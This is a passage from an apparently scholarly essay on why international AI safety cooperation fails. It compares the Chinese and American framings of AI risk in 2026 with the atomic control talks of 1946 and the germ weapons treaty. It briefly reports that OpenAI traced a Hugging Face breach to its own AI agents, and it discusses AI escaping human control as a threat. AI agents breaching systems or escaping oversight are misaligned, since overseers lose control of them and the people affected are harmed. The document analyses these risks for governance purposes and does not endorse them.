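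The power and interests of the people who promote each story within a country also matter. Scientists and campaigners often speak for humanity, while armed forces and intelligence agencies exist to protect the nation and have regular access to the officials who make the decisions.

Finally, leaders' own beliefs about threats matter. In September 2026 Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this has little reason to give up an advantage, and any advisers who fear losing control of AI must find another argument.

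Sears tested the theory on the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty against biological weapons, and AI from 2014. He found that the great powers had treated AI mainly as a means to national supremacy, and he counted the case as a failure of macrosecuritisation. His account ends within months of ChatGPT's release, before the first AI summit and well before the Hugging Face breach.

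The theory's definition is weak because whether states have done "too little" depends on how large the danger is, and for AI nobody knows. The theory also risks circular reasoning. If a historian decides which story won by looking at the policies that followed, the story can't also explain those policies. The fair way to use the theory is to identify what speakers want to protect before looking at what their governments do.

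Rival explanations also haven't been ruled out. In the 1980s, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sears's theory can explain this because no great power's position depended on refrigerants. But affordable substitutes were also becoming available, and states might have agreed for that reason alone.

### What China's leaders want to protect

On 13 September 2026, eleven days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Washington, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes the article as the most detailed and senior statement so far of Beijing's view of AI's security risks.

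The Los Angeles Times described the article as a warning about "runaway" AI, which is misleading. Chen listed six risks, which the Chinese financial site JRJ set out, and in none of them does a machine escape from human control:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up division.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
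- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive information to foreign AI products.
- Countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to justify blacklists and technology controls.
- Opaque algorithms and automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
- Warfare changes, as the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown.

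Most of these involve a human adversary. The fifth is closest to the fear of losing control, because it concerns decisions for which no one is clearly accountable, but Chen presented it as a problem of social governance.

Chen wanted above all to protect the party's rule. He wrote that abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", as quoted in Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Infobae that, for example, a fake video of Xi making an announcement could spread quickly and cause chaos.

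His remedies fit this reading. According to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, Chen put the party's overall leadership first, including its control of the internet and data. He then listed cooperation between departments, monitoring and early warning, innovation, law and publicity, and put international cooperation last. An official who saw AI mainly as a danger to humanity would probably have put international cooperation higher.

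Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated the opening of Chen's article, in which Chen drew eight principles from Xi's statements. The third is that China should consider "the well-being of all humanity". But Chen also called AI the main arena of global technological competition and urged a "systemic leap" in China's own capabilities. A reader in Washington could find support in the article for either of Sears's stories.

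The steps of securitisation are harder to apply to Chen than to an American politician. He was addressing officials, who could hardly reject the claim in public, so their silence wouldn't show that it had persuaded them. His main remedy, party leadership, was already the rule in China. The article may be as much a bid by one ministry for a larger role in AI policy as a warning. A US official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. This is possible, but the official was anonymous and the newspaper gave no way to check the claim.

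#### Xi's speech on human control

Two months earlier, on 17 July 2026, Xi had opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that focused much more on humanity. He said that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool", and that the faster it advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control. Xinhua reported that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run fast and steadily.

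The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* quotes Xi as saying in the same speech that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control" and opposing "overstretching the national security concept". With the second phrase, Xi was criticizing governments that restrict technology in the name of their own security, and his obvious target was American export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, explicitly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

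Xi has used different language at home, where an essay in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, quoted him in June 2026 as asking officials to prevent AI's potential risks and to safeguard "the people's interests and national security". So Xi spoke of humanity to an international audience and of the nation to a domestic one, while his security minister spoke of the party to officials. These concerns are compatible, since a system that nobody could stop would endanger all three, but they imply different bargains. A government that wants to protect humanity has reason to share information about accidents, while one that wants to protect a ruling party has reason to keep it inside the country. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that Beijing was making clear it would never trade data sovereignty and political security for international safety agreements.

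Xi's remarks on loss of control can't have been a response to public alarm about escaped agents, because he gave the speech three days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. Chinese officials had also been using this language for years. As Xinhua notes, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, already called for AI to be more controllable. Later American incidents may have made Chinese leaders more worried, as Chan believes, but the leaders had already voiced this concern.

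Official language doesn't show how much the concern affects work in laboratories. Concordia AI, a research group that tracks AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the Korea Times. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any model in the past year. Beijing could require such results without another country's permission. A People's Daily essay on 1 December 2026 still quoted Xi's July call for AI to be "safe and controllable" and described this as a condition for high-quality development.

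### Whose survival Americans have in mind

Chinese officials didn't welcome the American warnings of September 2026, even though they partly concerned a danger Xi had named in July. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". One reason was that many American warnings treat China as part of the danger.

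In a post on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards and proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, according to Bloomberg. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he also backed export restrictions on advanced chips and measures that would slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called his plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Amodei wanted to protect humanity from AI and democracies from China, and he probably saw these aims as compatible because a larger lead would give American companies time to slow down safely. A Chinese reader would notice that the plan first requires China to fall further behind.

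*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence would arrive within years and focused more narrowly on national security. A critic applying Sears's theory counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one clearly to AI ending the human species. Aschenbrenner wrote that he lost the most sleep over the possibility of an adversary such as China stealing the crucial model just before AI progress exploded. The critic objected that such an essay helps create the race it describes, because American officials who believe it will race, which will give China a reason to do the same.

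Word counts measure an argument only roughly, and Aschenbrenner also took the danger of losing control seriously. Like Amodei, he thought that a comfortable lead would give time to work on safety. Chen described AI in much the same competitive terms, so American essayists did not invent the rivalry. The critic could reply that this is how the process works, because every such statement in one capital is evidence for the national story in the other.

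Some campaigners try to use national security arguments to promote international cooperation. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, argued in the Los Angeles Times that Washington should treat superintelligence as a core national security threat, and then seek an international regime in which the United States and China monitor each other. His argument fits awkwardly into Sears's scheme, which associates national security claims with competition. Leahy's approach could work if officials became convinced that superintelligence endangers the nation more than the rival country does. The same reasoning could apply in Beijing, where the Chinese Communist Party might want foreign laboratories under control if it feared for its own rule. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, doubts this. He agreed that the party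 would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is behind.

Trump turned the public's fear into a security problem. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and added that only China was happy about it. He had also accused China of fuelling local opposition to data centres. On this view, citizens' objections endanger the nation because they help its enemy. Chen's first risk is similar, since he feared that hostile forces would use AI to turn Chinese people against each other and against the political system. Neither man treated public opinion as a reason to negotiate. A leader who sees popular fear as the work of a foreign rival can become less willing to compromise as that fear grows.

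### The same words in different documents

A few speeches can mislead, because speakers choose their words for the occasion. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied official documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They wanted to know why governments that all talk about safety and risk have such different rules.

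For each of the three, they built a network in which the points are words and a line joins two words that often appear near each other, within a stretch of 15 words. Common words appear near everything, so Guo and Zhang used a measure that corrects for this, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities that each word appears in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability that both do. The result is 1 if the words appear only together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict. The researchers dropped weak links, but kept some links of essential words such as "AI" and "safety" based on simple counts.

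They then identified the words with the most links (degree centrality) and the words linked to other well-connected words (eigenvector centrality). They took the first measure to show what a government sees as the problem, and the second to show how it exercises power over that problem. Finally, they listed the words most closely associated with "safety".

| | European Union | United States | China |
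|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

*Figures from Guo and Zhang.*

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China govern different things under one name. The EU certifies a product before it enters the market, the United States manages the performance of systems in sectors such as schools and workplaces, and China controls content and services to keep society stable. They call this structural incommensurability. In their view, talks fail even when the parties share the same values, because they have no common object to discuss.

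If they are right, a communiqué that promises "safe" AI may commit each side to something the other didn't intend. Chen's article illustrates the problem, because to a Chinese security official, part of being safe is not spreading political rumours.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it may be central to the Chinese network partly because Chinese uses one word where English uses two. The centrality scores are also close together. Most of the published degree scores are multiples of 1/49, which suggests networks of about 50 words. If so, "risk" has only one more link than the next word in the American network, "AI" at 0.367. Rights and privacy are also among the best-connected ideas in the American documents, which seems closer to Biden's approach than to that of Trump, who revoked Biden's order when he returned to office.

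It is also debatable whether these documents show securitisation at all. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would probably have described an EU official's check of a company's technical files as ordinary regulation, because it does not suspend the normal rules. States do not need a common theory of safety to make a deal. Two governments can promise to warn each other if an AI system attacks a power grid, even if one also worries about rumours and the other about biased hiring software.

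### The case for ordinary risk management

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments should mostly avoid security claims about AI. They distinguish three ways to talk about a danger. A threat is a direct harm to something valuable, usually with an enemy behind it, and justifies exceptional measures. A risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, and calls for precautions and safety margins. The third way is ordinary politics, in which people weigh the danger against other goods and compromise.

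They examined 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientific groups, Aschenbrenner's essay and articles from CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes for subjects such as control, regulation and adversaries, then counted which codes occurred together. "Control" occurred with "risk" 106 times and with "threat" 14 times, while "regulation" occurred with them 66 and 7 times. Both ratios are much larger than the overall ratio of "risk" to "threat", which was about three to one. The ratio for "security" was smaller, at 145 to 90. "Adversary" and "regulation" occurred together only once.

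American institutions usually discussed controlling AI in terms of risk, though the framing depended partly on who was speaking. Biden's executive order was mostly about risk and regulation but also invoked national security. Scientific and technical organisations were the most likely to describe AI as a threat to all humanity. Two of the texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, made no security claims.

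The researchers conclude that risk management leads to more lasting and cooperative policies because it needs no enemy. This is plausible, but they counted words in American documents, which doesn't show which policies lasted or whether other states cooperated. They also searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample will contain more security talk than American policy as a whole. The sample also predates Trump's second term.

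People who favour presenting AI as a security threat have two main replies. The first is that ordinary politics works by trial and error, and a state that lost control of its armed forces or power grid to a machine might not get another chance. The second is that AI is not a prominent issue, so measures to govern it can wait for years if they don't seem urgent. Declaring that survival is at stake is one way to give them higher priority.

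Both replies assume that the person who raises an alarm can control what happens next, but Sears's theory suggests they can't. A scientist may warn of a danger to humanity, and a defence ministry may accept the urgency but treat it as a danger to the nation. A warning about risk has no named enemy, so it is less useful to the ministry. But some safeguards need secrecy and the help of security agencies, whatever the motive. A company trying to stop foreign spies from stealing a dangerous model is protecting the nation and, if the spies would be careless with it, everyone else.

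### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that it would be entirely good if the story about humanity won. They were responding to a 2020 article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework that gives humanity the place the state has in national security. They credit Sears with being among the first to think carefully about what security means for people who study threats to human survival, but they ask who would decide what humanity needs.

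In the original theory, Buzan and Wæver described security as it worked among states, with an emergency, a division between us and them, and a ruler who decides when the rules no longer apply. Sears kept this logic but changed what it protects, and Hobson and Corry suspect that all three features carry over. Someone still has to declare the emergency and choose the measures, and in practice that would be the states and experts who already have power. Hobson and Corry warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and recall that colonial powers committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation while classing some people as savages.

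They are also less comfortable with the language of risk than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. A threat is specific, so an emergency can end when the threat does. Risks are conditions that might one day lead to harm, and they have no obvious limit. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019, which they read as leading towards surveillance of the whole planet, because anyone might one day be able to build something catastrophic. A government that treated every powerful computer as a possible source of disaster could justify a great deal of inspection.

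Events in 2026 give their suspicion some support. Xi and Amodei both spoke for humanity, but neither's proposal would reduce his own influence. China was proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give Beijing more say over the rules, and Amodei proposed that his own company, its competitors and the democracies coordinate the response.

A defender of Sears can answer that if people refuse to speak for humanity, those who speak for the nation will still decide who counts and what the emergency permits. Some institutions also have a better claim to speak for humanity than others. The UN's AI panel, for instance, can only advise, but its mandate comes from the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. And someone who gains from a warning may still be right.

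Hobson and Corry called the idea of a common human interest perhaps desirable. Their objection is strongest when the measures apply to people other than those proposing them. Leahy's proposal would open both American and Chinese laboratories to monitoring. Slowing China so that the United States can lead would mostly burden China. Xi called for human control but left each government to decide what its own companies must do.

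## How fear of a rival displaced a shared fear: atomic energy and germ weapons

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled the technology everywhere. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused the terms. In 1972 both governments signed a ban on germ weapons that included no right of inspection. Sears's theory, in which restraint fails when leaders fear a rival more than the common danger, explains the atomic deadlock fairly well. It explains the germ weapons treaty less well, because the rivals signed it during the Cold War.

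### The scientists' warnings

Physicists came up with the idea of international control while the bomb was still secret, so it can't have come from public fear. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the Allied bomb project, put the idea to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, while the wartime alliance still held. They refused that September and asked for enquiries to make sure he was not passing information to the Russians.

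In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory tried again, in a report to the secretary of war. They wrote that without an agreement "the race for nuclear armaments will be on in earnest" no later than the morning after the United States revealed the weapon. An agreement would require states to give up some sovereign rights and let an outside body control parts of their economies, such as the supply of uranium ore.

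Other scientists had put their hopes in secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Katja Grace, examines how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research quiet, and finds that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Another, by Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got through the wartime project's security. The Soviet government already had much of the secret when Americans began to argue about whether to share it.

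After Hiroshima, the scientists took their case to the public. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of Collier's magazine, "I write this to frighten you." He and his colleagues hoped that frightened citizens would demand international control of atomic energy.

By then governments had agreed to talk. Harry Truman told Congress in October 1945 that he would seek international arrangements, and in November the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. The campaign can't have caused these decisions, though the shock of Hiroshima probably made them easier. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the period Hatz summarises, argue that between 1944 and 1951 the bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of crisis led people to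 take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The State Department needed a plan for the new commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the plan, and David Lilienthal, who ran the government's power dams in the Tennessee Valley, led a board of five consultants. Of the consultants, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer influenced the plan most. The department published their report on 28 March 1946.

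The consultants first considered outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance, but they concluded that "inspection and similar police-like methods" could not provide security by themselves. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so an inspector in a uranium plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do later. The owners would know the plant far better than he did, and their government would have strong reasons to mislead him.

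The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. States and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Inspectors would have a much simpler job, because only the authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant. Any such plant run by a state would be a violation, whatever the state said it was for.

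The consultants also wanted the authority to spread its plants among countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its own soil would not gain a monopoly. The seizure would warn other countries, which could then arm themselves. The report proposed no punishment beyond this.

The plan would have transferred sovereignty in the strict sense, because every state, including the United States, would have lost the right to decide what happened in some of the most important factories and mines on its territory.

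### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom many senators trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch kept the international authority but did not insist that it own the dangerous activities, asking instead for "managerial control or ownership" of them. He also added punishment for violators because he thought the consultants had been too soft on them.

Baruch also wanted to stop any state from blocking that punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have protected itself from any penalty. He told the commission on 14 June 1946 that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

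*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes the best-known line of Baruch's speech, that the delegates had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", and his warning that failure would make every man "the slave of fear". Baruch was speaking for the species, but in the same speech he said that no country would "relinquish any winning weapons" without a guarantee of its safety. The speech drew on both of Sears's stories, and its conditions for giving up weapons came from the national one.

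### The Soviet answer

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed to reverse the order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. States would then discuss controls, and the veto would stay.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
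|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns and runs them | International authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Inspection on national territory | Authority looks for secret mines and plants | Authority has free access to look for them | None specified |
| Punishment | Warning gives other states time to respond | Penalties that no state can veto | National law, with the veto intact |
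| American bombs | Hand over in stages | Give up once controls work | Destroy within three months |

On 1 July, during the talks, the US Navy and Army exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

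### Why the plan failed

Baruch's critics blamed the clause removing the veto on punishments for giving Moscow an easy objection. The clause was also less useful than it sounded, because punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war or something close to it, and the other powers would decide whether to take that step regardless of any UN vote.

Later Soviet offers suggest that ownership was a bigger obstacle. In June 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic international inspection of atomic plants but still refused to let an international body own them. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants had proposed international ownership before Baruch became involved, so Moscow would probably have rejected their version too. Western countries and their friends had a comfortable majority in the UN, so to Moscow an international authority would have looked like a group of capitalist governments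 running part of Soviet industry.

The plan was also unequal in a way that redrafting could not fix. If it had collapsed halfway, American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet engineers would have lost years of work by waiting. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Gromyko's proposal favoured the Soviet Union instead, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet programme. The Soviet Union did have a programme, which Stalin had made an emergency priority in August 1945, and he seems never to have seriously considered international control.

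Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that the system of sovereign states assumes history will go on indefinitely. Anyone who says that humanity's time may run out therefore challenges that system, and its officials tend to assume the world can live with atomic weapons forever. They trace this habit in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in climate talks from 1987 to 1992. It may describe how officials came to accept the bomb, but in 1946 they had a more immediate reason to hesitate. The United States had perhaps a dozen bombs at most, which could destroy cities but not humanity, and hydrogen bombs were still six years away.

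#### What Americans wanted

American opinion probably made a deal harder. In August 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should keep the secret of the bomb or put it under the control of the UN Security Council. About seven in ten wanted to keep it and about one in seven chose the Council. Other surveys that autumn found large majorities for secrecy.

The question made people choose between giving a secret away and keeping it, and didn't mention inspections of other countries. Someone who answered "keep it" might still have accepted Baruch's plan, which released the most sensitive information last. Even so, senators could read the result as a warning. In December 1945 Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, complained to Truman that the secretary of state might give information to Moscow before any safeguards existed. Truman chose Baruch partly to calm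 such senators. In August 1946 he signed a law that forbade officials to share atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

Urey had assumed that frightened people would want the bomb under common control, but many apparently preferred that their own country keep it. The CBS News poll of September 2026 found a similar conflict in American views of AI and China.

### Why germ weapons were easier to give up

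In 1968 Britain proposed at the disarmament talks in Geneva that states deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both. In November 1969 Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the US military to destroy its stocks. The Soviet Union gave up this demand in March 1971, and that August it and the United States presented identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

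Nixon thought he had little need for the germ weapons he gave up. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. Only Japan, in its war against China, had used them on a large scale in modern times. American trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over wide areas, but Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers also saw that germ weapons were cheap. If the United States kept developing them, poorer states might learn how to kill on a scale then possible only for nuclear powers.

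Public alarm had some influence, though it was mostly about chemicals, not germs. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and protesters objected to tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Yet Nixon kept his stock of lethal chemical weapons and only promised not to use them first. If public fear had decided the matter, he would more likely have given up chemical weapons and kept germ weapons.

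#### A ban without inspectors

The convention forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants had tried to spare atomic inspectors from having to judge intent. Intent is even harder to judge with germs, because a vaccine factory can use the same tanks as a weapons plant, and a laboratory studying defences against an agent must work with that agent.

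The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five security agreements and notes that this convention has no formal process for inspection or verification. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto the response. The convention left states with nearly all the powers over ownership, inspection and punishment that Baruch's plan would have taken from them.

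Western governments accepted this because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and because they thought cheating would bring little gain. They underestimated how much the Soviet Union would cheat. Within about two years of signing, it began to build a large secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Defectors exposed the programme a decade later. One, Ken Alibek, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to check. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal companies' proprietary information.

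By Sears's test, the convention looked like a success in 1972, when the American programme had already ended, but anyone who knew about the Soviet programme would have called the convention a failure. *Against Aschenbrenner* attributes to Sears the view that the national story prevailed repeatedly in the twentieth century. The germ weapons case fits that view only if we count the Soviet Union's secret programme. The low value that states put on the weapons is a better explanation for their signing than any change in what they feared.

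### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to remove

By the time people agreed that nuclear weapons could end civilisation, the United States and the Soviet Union had built their defences around them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage people can't agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they can, armies, industries and alliances depend on it and it is hard to remove, which social scientists call lock-in.

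The article's other argument is about frequency. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, at the cost of a far worse one if deterrence ever fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% in any year and does not change. The chance of at least one such war within *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 4% over a four-year presidential term, 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. A president who cares mostly about his own term may find 4% acceptable if the weapons also prevent an ordinary war. His successors can reason in the same way each time.

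Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the living get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. He adds that Americans and Russians give surprisingly high odds of nuclear war in surveys, but probably do not think it is imminent, and see no easy solution. Howard Schuman and colleagues found much the same in 1986, when people ranked unemployment and inflation above nuclear war because those problems were immediate. Widespread fear can therefore last for decades while putting very little pressure on a government.

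Rendall says that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts. This claim assumes that the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the total chance of war would level off at about 18%, however long the weapons lasted. Governments have improved communications and cut stockpiles, which may have lowered the risk. Nobody can measure the yearly risk, so nobody knows whether it is falling fast enough.

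The germ weapons case also limits the argument about lock-in. Nixon closed the US biological programme even though it had run for more than 25 years and had its own laboratories, officers and budget. An established programme is much harder to close when leaders believe that it protects them.

Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty and the unequal capacities of states make cooperation on a new technology very hard at first, and that it gets easier with time while lock-in grows. The growing lock-in supports campaigners who want a treaty on AI as early as possible, but the initial difficulty of cooperation does not.

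### How far the nuclear analogy holds for AI

In the works Hatz reviews, scholars use nuclear history to describe rivalry over AI more precisely, to find out what is likely to fail, and to make bold proposals respectable. These uses don't require AI to resemble a bomb closely, and Hatz thinks the usual objection, that the two are too different, misses the comparison's purpose.

Her method favours that conclusion somewhat. She included only works that examined a nuclear case in sufficient depth and drew recommendations from it, and people who thought the comparison worthless would rarely have written such a work. The differences still matter when someone proposes to copy an institution, as in the argument over a global AI regulator.

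#### Visibility

Several scholars in Hatz's review contrast the broad agreement after Hiroshima with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. But that agreement was mainly about how destructive one bomb was, which the public could see without explanation. It didn't extend to who should give up what. A disaster involving AI might likewise lead people to agree on the danger but not on who should make which concessions.

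AI is also harder to detect than a large, radioactive uranium plant, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Some scholars therefore want to control the advanced chips that developers need, much as Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants wanted to control uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that only a few companies make such chips, but that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments prepare the methods in advance and concentrate on hardware.

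#### Ownership by firms

In 1946 the American government owned the plants that made its bombs, so Truman could offer them to an international authority if the Senate agreed. Today private companies own the leading American AI laboratories. To make an offer like Baruch's, a president would first have to take property from shareholders or force companies to accept foreign managers, and those companies can lobby against it.

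Companies also sell AI to ordinary customers, which gives it far more defenders than germ weapons ever had. AI may therefore become entrenched faster than the bomb did, for reasons that have little to do with war. But firms are subject to national law, so a government can make them report accidents or limit what they build without asking a rival's permission or giving up any of its own authority.

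#### The danger of use and the danger of misconduct

A bomb does nothing until people decide to use it or make a mistake with it. An AI system that escaped control would endanger whoever had built it, even if nobody had ordered an attack. Secretly building atomic bombs in 1950 gave a state a weapon, but a state that secretly built an AI it couldn't stop would probably be the first victim. Two governments that believed this should have less reason to fear cheating, and less need for the intrusive inspection that Moscow refused.

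However, leaders will fear losing control of an AI system only if they believe it could happen. A leader who trusts his own engineers will expect to control the system and will see it as a weapon like any other. He may also think that a rival's carelessness is a reason to finish first. In a model of a technology race that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that safety work can sometimes raise the total risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

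People also disagree about whether the danger from AI would persist as the nuclear danger has. Some expect a single dangerous transition, after which humans either have reliable control of AI or have lost it. The calculation about yearly risk would then apply only until the transition was over. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that making AI do what people intend is more likely to be a long and messy effort. If so, each government could again accept a small risk and leave the rest to its successors.

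Germ weapons are in some ways the closer parallel to a machine that nobody can stop, because they too could harm the side that released them. That risk made military officers less keen on them. But Nixon could still rely on nuclear weapons when he gave up germ weapons, whereas neither the United States nor China has a substitute for advanced AI.

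## How public opinion reaches negotiators

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American atomic plan partly because senators trusted him, so in effect Truman was bargaining with the Senate before Baruch began negotiating with the Soviet delegate. Public opinion often enters international talks this way. Few citizens read draft treaties, but some people at home can refuse to approve a treaty or carry it out, and a government that expects a refusal will change its offer in advance.

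### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gave the standard account of how public opinion reaches negotiators. He described negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators bargain to reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each must win approval for it at home.

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any decision a government needs to endorse a deal or carry it out. Examples include the US Senate's two-thirds vote on a treaty and a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme that its government has promised to foreign lenders. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, Japan's armed forces had a special say over a naval treaty. In China today, the party leadership and the security ministry would presumably be among those with such a say over an AI agreement.

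A government's win-set is the range of agreements it could get accepted at home. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a small win-set can be useful in bargaining, because a negotiator can say he would gladly accept a proposal but could never get it approved at home. During talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

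A leader can also sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. The other side may find it hard to tell the two apart, and fear of either can prevent an agreement.

Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. In each country, a faction in the government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it adopted alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed". American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press the United States harder on oil imports.

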